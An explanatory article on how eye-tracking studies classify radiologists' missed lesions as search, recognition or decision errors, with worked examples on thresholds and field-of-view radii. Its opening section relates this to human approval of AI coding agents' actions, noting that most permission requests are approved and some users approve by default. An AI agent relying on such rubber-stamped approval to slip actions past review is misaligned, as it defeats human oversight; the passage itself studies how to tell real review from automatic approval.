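# Classifying radiologists' missed lesions by gaze, and what gaze can show about human review of AI agents' actions

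## The three kinds of missed lesion and the study that defined them

Radiology researchers classify missed lesions by gaze to work out why someone reading a medical image failed to report a visible abnormality (a lesion). They record the reader's eye movements and sort each miss by whether the gaze came near the lesion and how long it stayed there. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody introduced the scheme in 1978 and found that readers had looked at most of the lesions they missed. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average, which is a long time to look at one spot. They spent about twice as long on the nodules they reported.

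This matters wherever people treat looking as evidence of checking, as they are starting to do when supervising AI agents. An agent is a program that carries out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code. Before it executes a command, changes a file or reaches an outside resource, the software can ask a person to allow or refuse the action. People suspect that many approvals are automatic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 20.6% admitted to approving by default. A high approval rate proves little on its own, since most requests are probably harmless. An eye tracker could record whether the person looked at the command before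 clicking, but it is unclear whether that would show they had evaluated it. Radiology researchers have studied the same problem with lesions for nearly fifty years.

### What an eye tracker records

Most modern eye trackers shine near-infrared light at the eye and film it. The software uses the position of the light's reflection on the cornea, relative to the centre of the pupil, to compute where on the screen the person is looking (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). The output is a series of timestamped screen positions.

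Those positions are informative because people see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region of the retina, and acuity falls off with distance from it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), a study of radiologists reading chest films, gives the span of foveal vision as one to two degrees of visual angle, or one to two centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. A chest film is far bigger, so the reader has to keep moving their eyes.

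The eyes pause on one spot, usually for a fifth to a third of a second, and take in detail, then jump to the next spot. The pause is called a fixation and the jump a saccade. The brain suppresses new visual information during a saccade (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, glossary). People make about four saccades a second, so they make about forty fixations in ten seconds of looking at a film. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, call the whole sequence a scanpath.

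Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends on or near one element, summed over all visits. Someone who looks at a rib for 300 milliseconds, looks away, then looks back for another 400 has a dwell time of 700 milliseconds on that rib. Nearby gaze counts partly because trackers are imprecise and partly because people can detect things slightly away from the point of fixation. The area around that point in which they can detect a given target is called the useful field of view, and its size depends on the target and the clutter around it.

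People are bad at knowing where they have looked, so asking readers is not a reliable substitute for tracking their eyes. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, viewers studied a scene for three seconds and then tried to click on twelve places where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Radiologists have the same trouble. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, cite recordings of readers who reported scanning a film adequately although their foveal vision had never covered large parts of the lungs.

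### What a miss is, and why its cause matters

A miss, or false negative, is a lesion that is visible on the image but that the reader does not report. A tumour that the X-ray failed to capture does not count. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace Humans for Detecting Lung Tumors on Radiographs?* (2024) cites studies in which readers overlooked about 20% of the lung cancers visible on chest films at the first reading. Whether a lesion was visible is usually judged after the diagnosis, by someone who goes back to the old film knowing where the tumour is. That knowledge makes a faint shadow easier to see, so "visible" slightly overstates how easy the lesion was to spot at the first reading.

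Readers might miss lesions because they skip parts of the film, so Carmody, Nodine and Kundel tried to make them cover all of it. Radiologists searched some films whole and others in six separate sections, which should have made them look more evenly. They found no more nodules when searching by section, and they raised 37% more false alarms. Carmody and colleagues attributed the false alarms to lost context, since a reader who sees one section at a time cannot compare a doubtful spot with the rest of the chest. If many misses had little to do with coverage, one would also expect searching by section not to reveal more nodules. To find out how many misses were of this kind, researchers had to check where the reader had looked in each case.

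### The 1978 study

For *Visual scanning, pattern recognition and decision-making in pulmonary nodule detection* (1978), Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of four readers searching chest films for nodules.

They interpreted the recordings with a model of reading in four steps. In orientation, the reader takes in the layout of the film. In scanning, the reader's gaze samples the lungs. In pattern recognition, the reader picks out a nodule from the ribs and blood vessels around it. In decision-making, the reader judges whether what they picked out is a nodule to report. They claimed that when a nodule is missed, gaze can show which step failed. Every step except orientation has a matching class of error.

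This example, with invented scan paths, shows how the sorting works. Three readers examine a film with a single nodule high in the left lung, half behind a rib, and all call the film normal.

A **search error** is a miss in which the gaze never came near the lesion. Reader A works down the right lung, crosses the heart and comes up the inner edge of the left lung, making about forty fixations in ten seconds. None of them lands within six degrees of the nodule. Whatever Reader A knows about nodules had no chance to come into play. (Some authors write "scanning error" for the same thing.)

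A **recognition error** is a miss in which the reader's gaze reached the lesion but stayed for less than a set threshold. As Reader B looks from the collarbone to the heart, one fixation falls on the nodule. It lasts 250 milliseconds, no longer than an ordinary fixation elsewhere on the film, and the gaze does not return. On the standard interpretation, Reader B had the nodule in sharp view but failed to separate it from the background.

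Reader C fixates the nodule for 350 milliseconds, looks at the matching rib on the other side, returns to the nodule for 500, looks at a blood vessel lower down, and returns for a final 400. The total dwell time is 1,250 milliseconds, about twice the 600-millisecond cut-off that, according to Brunyé and colleagues, the original work used. Reader C then reports nothing. This is a **decision error**, a miss in which the total gaze time on the lesion exceeds the threshold. The decision need not be deliberate. Wu and Wolfe say only that the reader knew, "implicitly or explicitly", that the spot deserved attention.

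The four readers made 20 misses in total: 6 search errors (30%), 5 recognition errors (25%) and 9 decision errors (45%). Later authors have repeated the published percentages many times, but the counts behind them are small. The table adds the range in which each true share plausibly lies, using Wilson's method for a 95% interval.

| Class | Misses | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | 6 | 30% | 15–52% |
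| Recognition error | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Decision error | 9 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Looked at (recognition and decision together) | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |

So decision errors could make up anywhere from a quarter to two thirds of all misses. The three intervals overlap too much to establish which class is largest. Even the main result, that readers had looked at most of the lesions they missed, is uncertain, because its interval extends down to 48%.

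The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 20 misses as independent even though they came from only four readers. A reader who is reluctant to call anything a nodule will tend to make more decision errors, and one difficult nodule can lead several readers to make the same kind of error. These problems don't make the 1978 result wrong. The idea behind the study was good, but the study was small, so support for the percentages has to come from the later work, which Wu and Wolfe describe as finding similar proportions.

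### The assumption about dwell time

Three years later, Carmody and colleagues, the same team, wrote more simply that no fixation had come within three degrees of the nodule in 30% of the misses, and that readers had fixated the nodule in the other 70% without reporting it. This version requires only the position of the gaze and a choice of radius. Dividing the 14 misses in which readers looked at the nodule into 5 recognition errors and 9 decision errors also requires an assumption about dwell time. It assumes that readers whose gaze stays on a nodule have registered something odd and are processing it intensively, and that readers whose gaze leaves quickly have registered nothing.

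Some early evidence supports it. In their 1981 experiment, Carmody and colleagues looked for what they called comparative scans, in which the reader fixates the nodule, jumps at least five degrees away and then comes back to it. Readers made such scans for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they fixated but did not report. This looks much like checking a doubtful spot against normal anatomy, and the researchers concluded that the readers had recognised a possible abnormality and then decided against it. The rise from 19% to 83% is the most persuasive part, because it ties the gaze pattern to the confidence that readers themselves stated. For the unreported nodules there is no such statement, so the conclusion that readers made a decision rests on gaze alone.

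How long someone looks at a spot also depends on more than how thoroughly they are examining it. Brunyé and colleagues list the difficulty of the material and the time needed to plan the next saccade among the influences on how long a fixation lasts. The eyes can also leave too early. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens in which people searched for a circle among letter Cs. On 5 to 55% of trials, they fixated the circle, moved on to the next item and then went back, apparently because their eyes had left before the brain had finished processing it. If a radiologist looked at a lesion this briefly and didn't return, the miss would count as a recognition error, even if another half second of looking would have been enough to recognize the lesion.

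Another problem is that the same threshold is used for every lesion. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021), a review of errors in searches with several targets, points out that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong class. A reader might need a full second to distinguish a faint nodule from the rib in front of it. If they looked away after 800 milliseconds, the miss would be counted as a decision error even though they never recognised the nodule. The 1978 numbers are small enough for a few such cases to matter. If just two of the nine decision errors were reclassified across the threshold, the two classes would have seven each.

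## Deciding whether a lesion was looked at

The dwell threshold only matters for lesions that the reader's gaze reached, so researchers first have to decide which lesions those were. They draw a region around each missed lesion and count the fixations inside it. If there are none, they classify the miss as a search error. The count depends on the tracker's accuracy, the software's definition of a fixation and, above all, the size of the region.

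### Tracker accuracy

Before a session, the reader looks at points whose positions are known, and the software uses them to convert eye images into screen positions. The conversion is never exact. In their 1981 experiment, Carmody and colleagues calibrated the tracker before and after every viewing of a film and kept only recordings accurate to within one degree. Four radiologists each viewed six films containing nodules, six times per film, and 136 of these 144 viewings met the standard. The nodules were 1.3 degrees wide, so an accepted recording could still be off by most of a nodule's width.

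The problem persists with later equipment. In *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, Ba, Shams and colleagues (2020) held each reader's head in a chin and forehead rest, kept the average error below one degree and checked for drift between cases. The lesions were only 0.8 degrees wide, and they still had to exclude one of their 20 readers for poor calibration. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested readers in a darkened space at a radiology conference and excluded 7 of the 24 because their recordings were poor or incomplete.

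Calibration errors tend to push the recorded gaze in a consistent direction, so a longer recording doesn't average them out. If the recorded position is a degree too far left, a reader who stares at a small nodule for three seconds will appear to have stared at the rib beside it. Researchers therefore need to count fixations that land near the lesion as well as on it, using a margin at least as wide as the tracker's error.

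### Turning samples into fixations

An eye tracker records gaze positions, and software has to group them into fixations. The software usually treats fast movement as a saccade and whatever lies between saccades as a fixation. Wolfe and colleagues recorded 250 positions a second and set the boundary at 40 degrees per second, or 0.16 degrees between samples. Ba and colleagues set it at 30 degrees per second and added a limit on acceleration.

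Researchers also choose how long a pause must last to count. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodule detection. They list a minimum duration for eleven of the studies. Ten used 100 milliseconds and one used 200. Wolfe and colleagues used 50.

If a reader's eyes pause on a nodule for 80 milliseconds and never return, the miss is a recognition error when the minimum fixation is 50 milliseconds, but a search error when the minimum is 100, because the pause no longer counts as a fixation. Most fixations last at least a fifth of a second, so the choice of minimum probably affects the classification of only a few misses. The size of the region can affect many more.

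### The size of the region

Carmody and colleagues describe the region in the 1978 chest study as a "3-deg useful field of view". They don't state whether three degrees is the radius or the diameter, which makes a fourfold difference to the area. For mammograms (breast X-rays), Wolfe and colleagues counted a mass as looked at if any saccade landed within 1.5 degrees of its centre or inside the box drawn around it, whichever was more generous.

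Rubin and colleagues counted a nodule on lung CT as looked at if it came within 50 pixels of the reader's point of gaze. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) reports that Rubin's group chose this distance by measuring how far each nodule was from the point of gaze when the reader recognised it. For 99.8% of the detected nodules, the distance was 50 pixels or less. This method is more principled than picking a round number, but it relies on the nodules that readers found. Missed nodules are probably fainter on average, and a reader's gaze may have to land nearer to them for the reader to pick them out. If so, 50 pixels is too generous for misses, and some missed nodules that count as looked at were never close enough to the point of gaze to be recognised.

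For liver CT, Mondal, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection*, added up all gaze within 40 pixels and two slices of the lesion. An abdominal CT image is typically 512 pixels across and covers 35 to 40 centimetres of the body, so 40 pixels would be about three centimetres. They put their tracker's typical error at about half that, or 15 millimetres in the body.

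| Study | Images | What counted as looking at the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 study, as described by Carmody and colleagues | Chest films | A fixation within a 3-degree field |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Mammograms | A saccade landing within 1.5 degrees of the centre, or inside the box around the mass |
| Rubin and colleagues | Lung CT | Gaze within 50 pixels |
| Ba and colleagues | Liver CT | A fixation whose surrounding circle, 2 degrees across, took in the lesion |
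| Mondal and colleagues | Liver CT | Gaze within 40 pixels and two slices |

An invented example shows how much the classification depends on the radius. Reader D misses a nodule low in the right lung. Only three fixations land near it: one of 280 milliseconds at 2.2 degrees away, one of 250 milliseconds at 4.1 degrees and one of 300 milliseconds at 4.6 degrees. The table shows how the miss is classified at three radii, with a dwell threshold of 600 milliseconds.

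| Radius of the region | Fixations inside | Dwell time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 degrees | 0 | 0 ms | Search error |
| 3 degrees | 1 | 280 ms | Recognition error |
| 5 degrees | 3 | 830 ms | Decision error |

Reader D's eye movements were the same in every row. A researcher who drew the small circle would conclude that Reader D should search more thoroughly, but one who drew the large circle would conclude that Reader D had considered the nodule and rejected it. Widening the circle can only reduce the number of misses classified as search errors. So when two studies report different shares of search errors, the first thing to check is whether they used the same radius.

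### The useful field of view

The best argument for a wide region is that a reader who can detect a nodule three degrees from the point of gaze had a chance to find it with any fixation within that distance. By this argument, the region should match the useful field of view, which several teams have tried to measure.

Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which Carmody's team showed readers chest films for 300 milliseconds, about as long as a single fixation. Readers had no time to search, so the researchers could control how far the nodule was from the point of gaze. At five degrees, the detection rate fell by half. In a separate study of readers searching for low-contrast nodules, Kundel and colleagues found that a field with a 3.5-degree radius was most effective. A circle with a five-degree radius has about twice the area of one with a 3.5-degree radius, so people relying on these results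 could disagree widely about how much of a film someone has examined.

It isn't surprising that they differ, because detection gets gradually worse with distance from the point of gaze, leaving no natural edge at which to draw the circle. Detection worsens partly because acuity falls and partly because of crowding, in which nearby shapes interfere with each other.

Ebner, Tall and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in the functional visual field for detection of lung nodules*, had six radiologists keep their gaze on a simulated mass while short video loops ran through the surrounding CT slices. The radiologists tried to spot a second, smaller nodule 2.5 to 10 millimetres away. The nodule's size affected detection most, followed by its distance from the mass, and both effects held for all six readers. The complexity of the surrounding lung also mattered. The readers differed substantially in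 how much each factor affected them, so a single radius will be too wide for some readers and too narrow for others, even with identical nodules.

Wolfe and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that the term covers three different things:

- The resolution field is the area in which the reader could identify the target if they attended to it.
- The attentional field is the area to which attention might actually go during the current fixation, without the eyes moving.
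- The exploratory field is the area in which the next fixation is likely to land.

These overlap, but they can differ. A reader might be able to identify a mass two degrees from fixation and never attend to it. They might also move their eyes to a distant spot because masses often occur there, without having detected anything. The 300-millisecond flash mostly measures resolution. An eye tracker records where the eyes go, so it measures the exploratory field well. Treating a nearby fixation as a look at the lesion requires an assumption about attention, which neither method measures directly.

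### How often readers notice a mass near their gaze

Wolfe and colleagues tested that assumption as well as eye movements allow. The 17 readers with usable data included six mammography specialists and seven residents (radiologists in training). The researchers asked each of them to read 80 mammograms, each showing a single view of one breast. Sixty contained one cancerous mass and 20 were normal. Readers either clicked on a mass, which ended the trial, or pressed a button to call the image normal.

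The researchers took every fixation that came before a reader's first look at the mass, measured its distance from the mass and checked where the eyes went next. If readers processed everything near the point of gaze, a mass two degrees away should nearly always have drawn the next saccade. It did so only about 30% of the time. The saccade might already have been under way when the reader noticed the mass, so the researchers also checked whether any of the next three saccades reached it. On trials where the reader eventually found the mass, the chance rose to about 60% for fixations two to three degrees away. (Their abstract gives about 33% for the next saccade and for the next three alike, but the detailed results support that figure only for the next saccade.)

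After a longer fixation, a reader's eyes were no more likely to go to the mass next and, if anything, were less likely to.

Readers' eyes landed on masses clearly more often than chance would predict, so they weren't moving at random. Wolfe and colleagues estimated the chance rate by pairing each fixation with a mass location from a randomly chosen case. They concluded that readers sample the information around each fixation and often move on before reaching the mass.

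The numbers have two other possible explanations. The useful field may shrink when a task is hard, in which case two degrees was too far away for some of these masses. Wolfe and colleagues consider this possibility. A reader could also notice a mass out of the corner of their eye and dismiss it without looking at it directly, although this is a less natural explanation for trials in which they went on to report it. None of the three explanations supports the claim that a reader has seen everything within a few degrees of a fixation; at best, a nearby fixation gave the reader a chance to notice the lesion.

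Wolfe and colleagues then replaced the usual circle with a probability. After subtracting the chance rate, they put the probability of processing a location at about 25% at the point of fixation, falling to 5% about ten degrees away. They combined fixations by multiplying the chances of failure:

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one fixation gives a 30% chance of processing a spot and another gives 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. At 25% each, a spot would need eight fixations to reach 90%. The formula assumes that fixations are independent, which Wolfe and colleagues admit is probably too simple. Someone who overlooks a mass once may well overlook it again for the same reason.

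By this measure, readers showed little sign of missing masses because they stopped looking too soon. When they missed a mass and called the image normal, they had covered about as much of it as they did on images that really were normal. Coverage on these trials was no lower for search errors than for other misses. These comparisons held when the researchers tried a field with a five-degree radius and a 70% chance of processing anything inside it, and when they tried a two-degree radius with certain processing, although the absolute amounts changed. Wu and Wolfe had recommended using coverage for such comparisons two years earlier, arguing that claims about which of two images a reader looked at more of are safer than claims about the percentage they looked at.

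About a third of the misses in this study were search errors. In a few of these, the calculated chance of seeing the mass was close to 100%, even though the reader's eyes had never come within 1.5 degrees of it, because so many fixations had landed a little further out. These readers had searched all around the mass, so "search error" is a poor description of what went wrong, although it correctly describes where their eyes went.

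### Scrolling through CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, or slices, which the reader scrolls through one at a time. Gaze therefore has a third coordinate, the slice on display. The workstation records the slice exactly, but the eye tracker measures the position within it with some error. This may be why the liver region that Mondal and colleagues used is so flat. Their slices were two millimetres apart, so two slices is only four millimetres of depth, compared with about three centimetres sideways.

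A reader can also fail to look at a lesion by never displaying the slices that contain it, or by looking somewhere else while those slices are displayed. Williams and Drew point out that the original scheme counts both as search errors, although the causes are probably different.

Drew and colleagues (2013) tracked 24 radiologists as they searched CT scans for lung nodules and found two broad approaches. Drillers keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the stack, then do the same for another part. Scanners look around one whole slice before moving slowly to the next. Wu and Wolfe suggest that rapid scrolling helps because a nodule pops in and out of view over a few slices, while a blood vessel continues through many and seems to move.

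Plotting all the fixations from such a search on a single image can badly overstate how much the reader has seen. For example, two readers might divide each slice of a 200-slice chest scan into quarters. Reader E scrolls through the full stack four times, watching a different quarter each time, and so looks at every quarter of every slice. Reader F scrolls through once, switching to a new quarter every 50 slices, and so looks at only a quarter of the volume. If all the fixations were plotted on one outline of the chest, both readers would seem to have covered everything.

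Researchers avoid this by marking the area around the gaze on each slice and combining these areas into a volume. The estimated coverage still depends heavily on the size of the field they assume. Drew and colleagues estimated that their readers covered 69% of the lung, using a five-degree field. Rubin and colleagues got 26.7% with a field of 2.6 degrees. The readers and scans also differed, but a wider field greatly increases the volume counted as covered. Ba and colleagues used two fields in the same study. They counted a lesion as looked at only if it was within about one degree of a fixation, but treated everything within 2.5 degrees of the gaze as covered. A missed lesion two degrees from the nearest fixation was therefore classified as a search error even though it was inside the covered volume.

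In the lung experiment, drillers covered more of the lung than scanners and found more nodules. Van De Luecht and Reed report search error rates of 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers, presumably as shares of each group's misses. Williams and Drew report that drillers made more recognition errors.

Some of that difference may come from the way researchers count. Williams and Drew cite a study in which readers detected lung nodules while scrolling at 25 to 30 slices a second. At that speed, a nodule that spans five slices is on the screen for no more than a fifth of a second per pass. If a driller's eyes happen to be resting on the right part of the lung, the gaze has reached the nodule, however briefly, so a miss counts as a recognition error. If a scanner is looking at the other side of the same slice, the miss counts as a search error, even though neither reader may have noticed anything.

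The drillers were also more practised, reading about 45 chest CTs a week compared with about 20 for the scanners, so practice may explain their results as much as drilling does. Ba and colleagues found that readers of liver scans who scrolled back and forth more often made fewer search errors on faint lesions, but those readers also spent longer on each case, which could explain the difference too. They also concluded that readers fall along a range between drilling and scanning, so dividing them into two groups is partly artificial.

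Zhang and Eckstein (2026), in *When to Drill and When to Scan*, told 12 people how to search, to separate the effect of the strategy from that of the person using it. Participants used each strategy to look for a large target that was visible in peripheral vision and a small one that was hard to see without looking straight at it. They gave one answer after 21 fixations and another after 80. Drilling was more accurate for the large target when time was short, and scanning was more accurate for the small target when there was plenty of time. The drillers' advantage with lung nodules may therefore not carry over to targets such as the tiny specks of calcium that radiologists look for in breast scans.

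## Setting the dwell time that separates recognition from decision errors

If a reader's gaze reached a missed lesion, researchers add up the time it spent there and compare the total with a threshold to separate recognition errors from decision errors. The threshold is hard to choose because eye-tracking records don't show when someone recognises a nodule. Researchers have used thresholds from about half a second to two seconds.

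### Half a second

Later authors report different thresholds for the 1978 study. Wolfe and colleagues say it was 480 milliseconds, and used that figure to classify their own readers' misses. Brunyé and colleagues say it was 600 milliseconds, for gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. They credit Kundel and Nodine without Carmody, so the two figures may come from different write-ups of the same work. The 120-millisecond difference is shorter than an ordinary fixation, but it changes how a miss is classified when the dwell time falls between the two thresholds.

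The best support for a threshold of about half a second came from a later experiment in which Carmody's team briefly showed readers chest films. According to Wolfe and colleagues, 300 milliseconds was enough for readers to detect 85% of the nodules they viewed directly. Brunyé and colleagues add that fixations longer than 300 milliseconds made readers' decisions more accurate but did not improve their recognition of nodules. If recognition takes about 300 milliseconds, a reader who has looked at a nodule for half a second has had time to recognise it, and probably spent the rest of the time deciding.

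This argument is weaker for missed nodules than for nodules in general. In the flash experiment, readers missed 15% of the nodules even when looking straight at them, and the nodules that readers miss in ordinary searches are probably more like those 15% than the rest. Faint nodules may take longer to recognise.

In an experiment reported in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993), four radiology residents judged whether a particular spot in a chest image contained a simulated tumour. The tumours were so faint that readers would normally detect fewer than half of them. Two lines on a blank screen showed the residents where to look, then the image appeared for either 200 milliseconds or two seconds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their average score was 0.63 after the short exposure and 0.66 after the long one,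 a difference that was not statistically significant. Four readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit from longer viewing. But if faint tumours took a second or more to recognise, ten times the viewing time would probably have helped more than this, so the residents seem to have got most of the information they could use in the first 200 milliseconds.

They also knew exactly where to look. A radiologist searching a whole film doesn't have that help and may need to look at a spot for longer before noticing that anything is there.

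### One second or two

The case for a one-second threshold comes from comparing how long readers look at spots they judge correctly and spots they judge incorrectly. In 1989, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski reported that readers looked for a long time at false positives, the normal spots they reported as nodules, and at most of the nodules they missed. They also estimated that readers make about one decision per second of scanning, or roughly one every four fixations. Because this is an average, some decisions must take less than a second.

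Krupinski and colleagues later reported that, in their group's work, readers gazed for an average of 0.51 seconds at tumour-free regions they correctly passed over, 2.44 seconds at tumours they missed and 2.76 seconds at tumours they reported. One second falls between the first two averages. In 2004, Manning and colleagues described one second as the generally accepted upper limit for fixations in which a reader detects something without recognising it.

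Dwell times for misses and correct rejections overlap more than their averages suggest. *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection* (Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues, 2006), a later study with more readers, found that half of the radiologists' misses involved no more than a second of gaze, while about a fifth of their correct rejections of normal tissue took more than a second.

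The comparison shows which unreported spots are most likely to contain a nodule, which helps in deciding where someone should look again, but it doesn't show when recognition ends and decision-making begins. Readers might look longer at missed nodules because they are weighing whether to report them, or because they are still trying to make out what is there. Either would produce the gap between 0.51 and 2.44 seconds.

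Researchers have also used the same one-second threshold to choose where a radiologist should look again. Krupinski and Borah describe a study in which six residents searched 40 chest images for 15 seconds each. Software then circled every place the resident had looked at for more than a second in total, and the resident looked again. Performance improved by 16%, whereas a second look without circles made no difference. But Krupinski and colleagues report that a later experiment achieved a 21% improvement by circling likely tumour sites without using gaze. The circles themselves seem to help, so the first result is little evidence that one second was the right choice.

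Mondal and colleagues used two seconds for liver metastases, citing earlier studies for the figure. A longer threshold makes some sense for this task because the reader has to find a dark spot in the liver and then tell whether it is a metastasis or something harmless, such as a cyst. The wide region they drew around each lesion would also have included gaze directed at other things. A higher threshold makes it less likely that this incidental gaze will cause a missed lesion to be classified as a decision error.

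A two-second threshold also has some support from research on chest films. Manning and colleagues found in 2006 that experienced readers made nearly all their correct rejections within two seconds. They suggested telling readers that a feature suspicious enough to hold their attention for longer is probably not innocent.

The drawback is that people can decide much faster than that. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might consciously dismiss a metastasis as a cyst in less than two seconds, and a few readers in their data appear to have done so. Their method classifies those misses as search errors.

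### Total time or longest visit

The same threshold can mean different things depending on how researchers measure dwell time. Wolfe and colleagues added up all the time a reader spent on the mass, including return visits. The software that circled places for a second look also used total time. In 2006, Manning and colleagues added fixations together when the one-degree areas around them overlapped, up to a total area of five degrees.

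*Understanding Search and Errors in Comparative Visual Search*, by Atkins, Moise and Rohling, describes the usual rule for a decision error in two different ways, first as a single fixation of more than about a second and later as fixations that add up to a second. Most fixations last no more than a third of a second, so hardly any miss would qualify as a decision error under the first version.

A compromise would be to use the longest single visit, meaning the longest unbroken run of fixations inside the region. This avoids adding unrelated glances together, but it ignores return visits, which are some of the best evidence that a reader noticed something. In the earlier example, Reader C looked at the nodule three times, for 1,250 milliseconds in total. With a 600-millisecond threshold, the miss is a decision error by total time but a recognition error by longest visit, which was 500 milliseconds,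 even though going back twice suggests that Reader C suspected something.

Returns like these are common. Wolfe and colleagues show the path of one reader who reached a mass on the second fixation, left, and returned on the sixth and again on the tenth. Across their experiment, they counted 630 first saccades to a mass and 870 later saccades that returned to it from elsewhere before the last arrival.

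Total time has the opposite weakness. Imagine that Reader G misses a nodule beside the root of the lung, where the large blood vessels enter. Readers' gaze often passes through this area. Reader G's gaze crosses the nodule five times on the way to other places, for 220 milliseconds each time. The total of 1,100 milliseconds makes the miss count as a decision error even at a one-second threshold, although Reader G never paused on it for longer than an ordinary fixation. The longer someone spends on a case, and the wider the region, the more often this will happen.

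Total dwell time is probably a better default than the longest single visit, because it includes return visits, which are informative. But it should be reported with the number of visits and the length of each, which would distinguish Reader C from Reader G.

Atkins and colleagues also used the pattern of gaze to classify borderline misses. Four radiologists searched pairs of side-by-side images for an artificial target that they could identify only by combining information from both. They missed 16 targets. Most of these misses were easy to classify, but two were borderline, with total gaze times of 1,183 and 1,450 milliseconds. Atkins and colleagues called the shorter one a recognition error because the reader had made only two fixations on the target in each image. They called the longer one a decision error because the reader had gone back and forth between the images, making three fixations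 on the target in one and four in the other.

Both judgements seem reasonable, but the researchers made them after the fact, and the 1,200-millisecond dividing line they then proposed rests on these two trials. It also may not apply to other tasks, because their readers had to compare two images feature by feature and often spent more than two seconds on targets they correctly identified.

### Ten misses at four thresholds

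Suppose a group of readers misses ten nodules, with total dwell times of 0, 0, 180, 350, 520, 700, 950, 1,300, 1,800 and 3,100 milliseconds. These invented times cover the range in which researchers have set thresholds. The last column shows the result when researchers use only two classes and, like Mondal and colleagues, count every miss below the threshold as a search error.

| Threshold | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors | Search errors if there are only two classes |
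|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 ms | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 600 ms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 ms | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2,000 ms | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Raising the dwell-time threshold from 480 to 2,000 milliseconds reduces the share of misses classed as decision errors from 60% to 10%, even though the readers did nothing differently. A hospital might conclude that its radiologists need help judging doubtful spots if it uses the lower threshold, or recognising nodules if it uses the higher one.

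The number of search errors stays at two as long as there are three classes. If there are only two classes, a two-second threshold makes nine of the ten misses search errors, even though readers had looked at seven of those nine nodules, one of them for 1.8 seconds. Someone comparing this 90% with the 30% from the 1978 study would think that the readers had searched far less thoroughly, but most of the difference comes from how search errors are defined.

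The classification can also depend on whether dwell is measured as total time or as the longest single visit. If the 1,300-millisecond total came from visits of 450, 400 and 450 milliseconds, the miss would count as a decision error at the first three thresholds using total time, but at none of them using the longest visit.

### Lesions that take longer to recognise

Even if researchers agreed on a threshold, it would misclassify some misses. A reader may look at a faint nodule for longer than the threshold without recognising it, so that a recognition error is classified as a decision error. A reader may also recognise a large, sharp-edged nodule at once and reject it within half a second. This is a decision error, but a 600-millisecond threshold would classify it as a recognition error.

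Krupinski and Borah describe a study in which six radiologists searched chest images that each contained one nodule. The radiologists looked longer at small, inconspicuous nodules than at large, conspicuous ones. They may have spent the extra time recognising the nodule or deciding about it, so the result doesn't prove that recognition was slower. Either way, a set of images with fainter nodules will tend to produce more decision errors at any fixed threshold.

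The equipment can have a similar effect. In another study that Krupinski and Borah describe, three radiologists and three orthopaedic surgeons read images of bone injuries on film and on a monitor, and spent longer on normal areas when using the monitor. Readers also spent longer on normal areas when displays were dimmer. If people look at everything for longer on one display, a threshold chosen for another will classify too many of their misses as decision errors. A figure from 1978, when readers used film, may therefore not suit a modern workstation.

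Researchers can check a dwell threshold by asking readers to say what they are considering as they search. Berbaum and colleagues had 20 readers describe the suspicious features they noticed in 58 chest films while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that classifying misses by these spoken accounts gave a smaller share of decision errors than using a single dwell threshold. Some readers had apparently looked at an abnormality long enough for the miss to count as a decision error, but never mentioned seeing anything suspicious there.

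This is the most direct evidence that a dwell threshold can overstate decision errors, but it isn't conclusive. Readers missed fewer abnormalities when they had to talk, so talking probably changed how they searched. They may also have rejected some spots without saying so, in which case the spoken accounts understate decision errors. The true share could lie between the two estimates.

The usual remedy is to report results at more than one threshold. Mondal and colleagues repeated their analysis at one second, which changed the class of 7 of their 75 metastases. They also plotted the misses in four bands of dwell time: under half a second, half a second to one second, one to two seconds, and over two seconds. This is better than a single percentage because readers can see how many misses fall close to the threshold.

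It also shows which conclusions depend on the threshold. In the ten-miss example, readers had looked at eight of the ten nodules at every threshold, so it is safe to say that they looked at most of the nodules they missed, at least for the chosen region. But most of the misses count as decision errors only at the 480-millisecond threshold.

Trying several thresholds doesn't change the fact that some lesions take longer to recognise than others. If one nodule takes 300 milliseconds and another takes a second, no single threshold will suit both. To do better, researchers would have to estimate the recognition time for each lesion, perhaps by flashing it to other readers for different durations. That would be a lot of work, and the times would still vary between readers.

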